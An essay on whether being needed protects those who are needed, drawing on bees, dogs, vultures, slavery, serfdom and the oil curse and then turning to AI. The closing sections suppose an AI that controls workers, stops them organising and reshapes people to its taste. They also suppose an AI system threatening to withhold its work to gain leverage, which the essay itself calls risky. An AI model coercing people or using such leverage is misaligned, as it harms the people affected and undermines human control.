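*Increased Acetylcholinesterase Expression in Bumble Bees During Neonicotinoid-Coated Corn Sowing* notes that beekeepers can help honeybees by replacing a failing queen, feeding a colony and controlling its parasites, and that wild bees get none of this help. Phiri, Fèvre and Hidano (2022) found in *Uptrend in global managed honey bee colonies and production* that the number of managed colonies rose by 85 per cent between 1961 and 2017, to 91 million, although it fell in Europe and North America.

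The number of honey bee colonies can grow even when a very large share of them die. American commercial beekeepers lost an average of 62 per cent of their colonies between June 2024 and March 2025, according to Honey Bee Watch's *Wild Honey Bees Receive New IUCN Red List Status* (2025). A beekeeper who starts with 1,000 colonies and loses 620 can split each of the 380 survivors into three and have 1,140. Like chicken farmers, beekeepers need enough animals, and can replace the ones that die.

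Honeybees do worse without keepers. Honey Bee Watch reports that wild honeybees are now officially endangered in the EU. IUCN's *Mounting risks threaten survival of wild European pollinators* (2025) lists at least 172 of Europe's 1,928 assessed wild bee species as threatened, up from 77 in 2014. Part of that rise comes from better records, since in 2014 there was too little data to assess more than half of the species. But habitat loss, the main threat, also affects more species now.

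Wild pollinators are useful too. *Addressing emerging issues in entomology* cites an estimate that animals provide $16 billion worth of pollination in the United States, $12 billion of it from honeybees. The other pollinators provide the remaining $4 billion, but they get much less legal protection and less attention from scientists. Honeybees have an advantage because beekeepers own them and can truck hives to orchards for a fee, while nobody can charge for pollination by wild bees.

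Suppose a hedge shelters wild bees worth $100 a year to each of ten farms. If the farmer who owns the hedge clears it to grow an extra $300 of wheat, that farmer gains $200 overall and the nine neighbours lose $900 between them. The owner therefore has a financial reason to clear the hedge, even though all ten farms need the bees.

Honeybees, unlike chickens, can leave. When a colony gets crowded, the old queen often flies off with about half of the workers to find a new home. Many beekeepers prevent this by giving the colony more room. Others clip the queen's wing so that she can't fly far. The risk of losing bees gives beekeepers a reason to improve the hive, but also to stop the bees from leaving.

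### Dogs

Dogs are the best case for Butler's view. There are about a billion of them, including strays, and Our World in Data calculates that together they weigh as much as all the wild mammals on land. Pet dogs in rich countries often get regular meals, medical treatment and a place on the sofa.

Most pet dogs do no work, so usefulness doesn't explain why people treat them well. Their owners want the company of one particular animal and would not exchange it for a healthier one. Its wellbeing is part of what they want, whereas a chicken farmer can get what he wants from a bird in pain.

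Dogs that people use have often fared worse. A 2016 inquiry into greyhound racing in New South Wales, Australia, found that the industry had killed between about 48,000 and 68,000 dogs in twelve years because they were too slow to race. In South Korea, farmers raised some dogs for meat while families kept others as pets. In January 2024, after keeping dogs as pets had become common, the country's parliament voted to end the dog meat trade from 2027. People's feelings about dogs had changed, and this helped the dogs raised for meat.

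People can love dogs and still breed them for harmful traits. Many bulldogs and pugs struggle to breathe because people have bred them to have very flat faces, which buyers find appealing.

### When people learn that they need a species

People might treat a species badly only because they have not realised that they need it. The decline of India's vultures is one test of this. The government banned diclofenac for animals in 2006, two years after researchers had traced the vultures' deaths to it. That was fast for drug regulation, and it helped that scientists had found another painkiller, meloxicam, that treated cattle without killing vultures. Officials acted before they knew how much the country had depended on the birds, because the estimate of how many people had died as a result of the decline came only in 2024.

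The ban was easy to evade because diclofenac remained legal for people, and shops sold farmers large vials of the human version. Richard Cuthbert and colleagues surveyed Indian pharmacies between 2007 and 2010 and found that more than a third still offered diclofenac for livestock. In 2015 the government limited human vials to a single dose. In 2023 it banned the use in animals of two more painkillers that harm vultures, aceclofenac and ketoprofen.

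The collapse slowed, but India's vultures did not recover. Vibhu Prakash and colleagues estimated that in 2015 the country had about 6,000 white-rumped vultures, 12,000 Indian vultures and 1,000 slender-billed vultures, down from tens of millions in total. Nepal also banned the drug in 2006. Conservationists there persuaded vets and pharmacies in whole districts to switch to meloxicam, and the country's vultures have partly recovered.

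So people did change their behavior when they learned that they depended on a species, though late and unevenly. A farmer with a sick cow still had the same reason to buy the cheapest painkiller, just as the owner of the hedge had reason to clear it. Vultures also had an advantage over chickens because they dispose of carcasses by living as they would anyway, so any measure that protects this service also protects the birds.

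### Workers who could not leave

Being needed has not ensured good treatment even for people, who can explain what they need and can refuse to work. In 1860 slaveholders in the United States held nearly four million people, whose market value exceeded that of all the country's railways and factories. Enslaved people grew the cotton that made up more than half of American exports. Owners depended on them completely, yet whipped them, sold their children and hunted down those who ran away.

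Slave owners protected their supply of labour, sometimes very selectively. The economic historian Richard Steckel studied the heights of enslaved people in shipping records. Young children were extremely short, which indicates severe malnutrition, but they grew unusually fast in adolescence, after they had started work. Steckel concluded that owners fed workers fairly well but gave too little food to small children, who were not yet old enough to work in the fields.

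The cost of replacing enslaved people also affected how they were treated. Ships brought about a million captives to Jamaica, but only some 310,000 enslaved people were alive there when slavery ended in 1834. The territory that became the United States received fewer than 400,000 captives but had ten times that many enslaved people by 1860. While the slave trade lasted, many Caribbean planters reckoned that buying an adult cost less than raising a child. Price was only part of the reason for the difference, because traders sold some of the captives in Jamaica on to other colonies, and sugar work and tropical disease killed many more. Once campaigners in Britain threatened the slave trade, planters needed more births, so they began to offer mothers lighter work and small rewards, but they still did not free anyone.

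Being needed can even lead to worse treatment. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that landowners have most to gain from forced labour when workers are scarce, because free workers could then demand high wages. Both higher wages and forced labour followed in Europe after the Black Death of 1347–51 killed at least a third of the population. English landlords tried to hold wages down by law, but peasants left for employers who paid more, and over the next century real wages roughly doubled and serfdom faded away. Farther east, landlords gradually won laws that tied peasants to the land, and in 1649 Russia abolished their remaining right to leave. Historians still argue about why the two regions diverged, but a shortage of workers did not guarantee good treatment.

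Enslaved people gained power when they could stop work or escape. At Christmas 1831, as many as 60,000 enslaved Jamaicans joined a strike for wages that became a revolt. The authorities crushed it and killed hundreds, but the revolt helped to persuade the British Parliament that slavery could not last, and Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833. During the American Civil War, roughly half a million enslaved people escaped to the Union army's lines, which deprived the Confederacy of their labour. A mass movement of people who did not own slaves and thought slavery was wrong also did much to bring about British abolition.

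### Taxes, oil and the intelligence curse

Rulers have sometimes granted rights to people whose money or service they needed. Charles I governed England without Parliament for eleven years and recalled it in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war with the Scots. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when the army was drafting men to fight in Vietnam before they were old enough to vote. But Stalin's government drafted some 30 million soldiers in the Second World War and held no free elections afterward.

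The political scientists Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien suggested in 1985 that rulers bargain most with taxpayers who can move or hide their wealth. A ruler would therefore bargain more with a merchant, who can take silver abroad, than with a farmer, who can't move a field. On this account, kings listened to people because those people could withhold what the king needed, not merely because he needed it.

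If so, governments with another source of money should listen less to their citizens. Michael Ross tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He reported in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income, religion and other differences. He suggested three reasons. Oil states can keep taxes low and spend generously, so citizens have less cause to demand a say. These states can also afford large security forces. And oil wealth does little to move people into jobs that make it easier to organise.

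Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, arguing that oil-rich autocracies may have been autocratic for older reasons, so comparing them with other countries proves little. They instead followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make it less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the effect began only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and could spend most of the profits themselves. When they split Haber and Menaldo's own data at that point, they found that oil hindered democracy in the later period. Their explanation is reasonable, but limiting it to recent decades leaves fewer cases to support it. There is better evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it turns democracies into autocracies.

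Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the argument to AI in a 2025 series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments and companies that depend on AI for income to lose their incentive to invest in people's schooling and health. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread control of it widely. They also want stronger democratic institutions, and technical defences against AI disasters so that governments have less excuse to concentrate power.

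AI could have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil-rich king still needs human soldiers and police. AI income could also reach nearly every country at once. But the effect could be weaker if competition between AI developers drives prices down and leaves most of the gains with customers, whereas an oil field belongs to whoever controls the land above it.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it saved much of the money in a public fund. Its case supports building good institutions before the windfall arrives, but it is less reassuring about AI because Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government still needed them.

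### What protects the one who is needed

In these cases need protected the supply. It protected the supplier's welfare only if the supplier could withhold something, bargain or leave, or if someone powerful cared about the supplier for its own sake:

| Who was needed | Could they withhold or leave? | Did anyone powerful care about them? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat chickens | No | Some voters and campaigners | Poor, with some legal limits |
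| Managed honeybees | Partly, by swarming | Some beekeepers | Regular care, heavy losses |
| Pet dogs | Hardly | Most owners | Usually good |
| Enslaved workers | At great risk | Abolitionists, eventually | Brutal until abolition |
| English labourers after the plague | Yes | Few landlords | Higher pay, more freedom |
| Taxpayers with movable wealth | Yes | Not necessarily | More say in government |

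Wild bees and vultures show that people can fail to preserve even the supply of something they need when each person who harms it bears only a small part of the loss.

This argument could become circular, because any good treatment can be explained by saying that somebody must have cared. It is useful only with separate evidence of caring, such as owners paying vets to treat dogs that do no work. The most useful cases are those in which need stayed the same while one other condition changed. English landlords wanted labour as much after their peasants began to move as before, and Korean dog farmers had the same use for dogs in 2024 as in 2014. In both cases, the treatment or the law still changed.

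Self-interest can also lead to good treatment when treating workers well raises output, which depends on the job. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that slaveholders relied on pain for work that took effort and was easy to watch, such as cutting cane, and on rewards for work that took care. A frightened craftsman can ruin a valuable piece, and no one can prove that he meant to.

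### If AI needed people

An AI that needed human labour would have a reason to keep enough people alive to supply it. If it needed 40 million workers, the estimate used earlier, and each lasted ten years, it would have to replace 4 million a year. It could do so easily, since about 130 million babies are born annually. It would therefore have little more reason to look after any one worker than a Jamaican planter had while slave ships were still arriving.

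Domar's argument also counts against the second reading. If human workers were scarce and valuable, an AI that controlled everything else would gain a lot by preventing them from leaving or organising, and it could watch them far more closely than any landlord watched his serfs.

People would be treated best in work that requires care and is hard to check. A technician who repairs chip-making machines could damage them in ways that take weeks to discover, so keeping technicians content might take an AI less effort than guarding against sabotage. This would protect technicians only until the AI could check the repairs itself or do them with robots. It would not help people whose work the AI did not need, unless the technicians insisted on better treatment for them too.

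An AI might instead care about people for their own sake, as most owners do about their pet dogs. But an AI that was fond of people could still harm them by shaping them to suit its own tastes, as people have done with bulldogs.

### If people needed AI

The same pattern applies if AI systems have interests, which remains uncertain. People who depended on AI would protect the supply by guarding data centres and backing up weights. They would not need to protect any particular copy, because a new one costs almost nothing and can be made faster than a farmer can replace a chicken.

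Suffering would also be harder to notice in an AI system than in a chicken. Anyone can see that a chicken is lame, but an AI system's words are poor evidence of what it feels, if it feels anything. Developers also shape AI systems' preferences, much as breeders shaped how fast chickens grow. They could train a system never to object to its work, so a lack of complaints would not prove that nothing was wrong.

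An AI system could get better treatment by threatening to withhold its work, as strikers do. People should be wary of relying on this, because if society couldn't function without the system, it could also demand things that harmed people. Legal protection would be safer, as long as people could still switch to another system. The law might bar a company from running a system in ways that harmed it, without giving the system the power to shut down a hospital.
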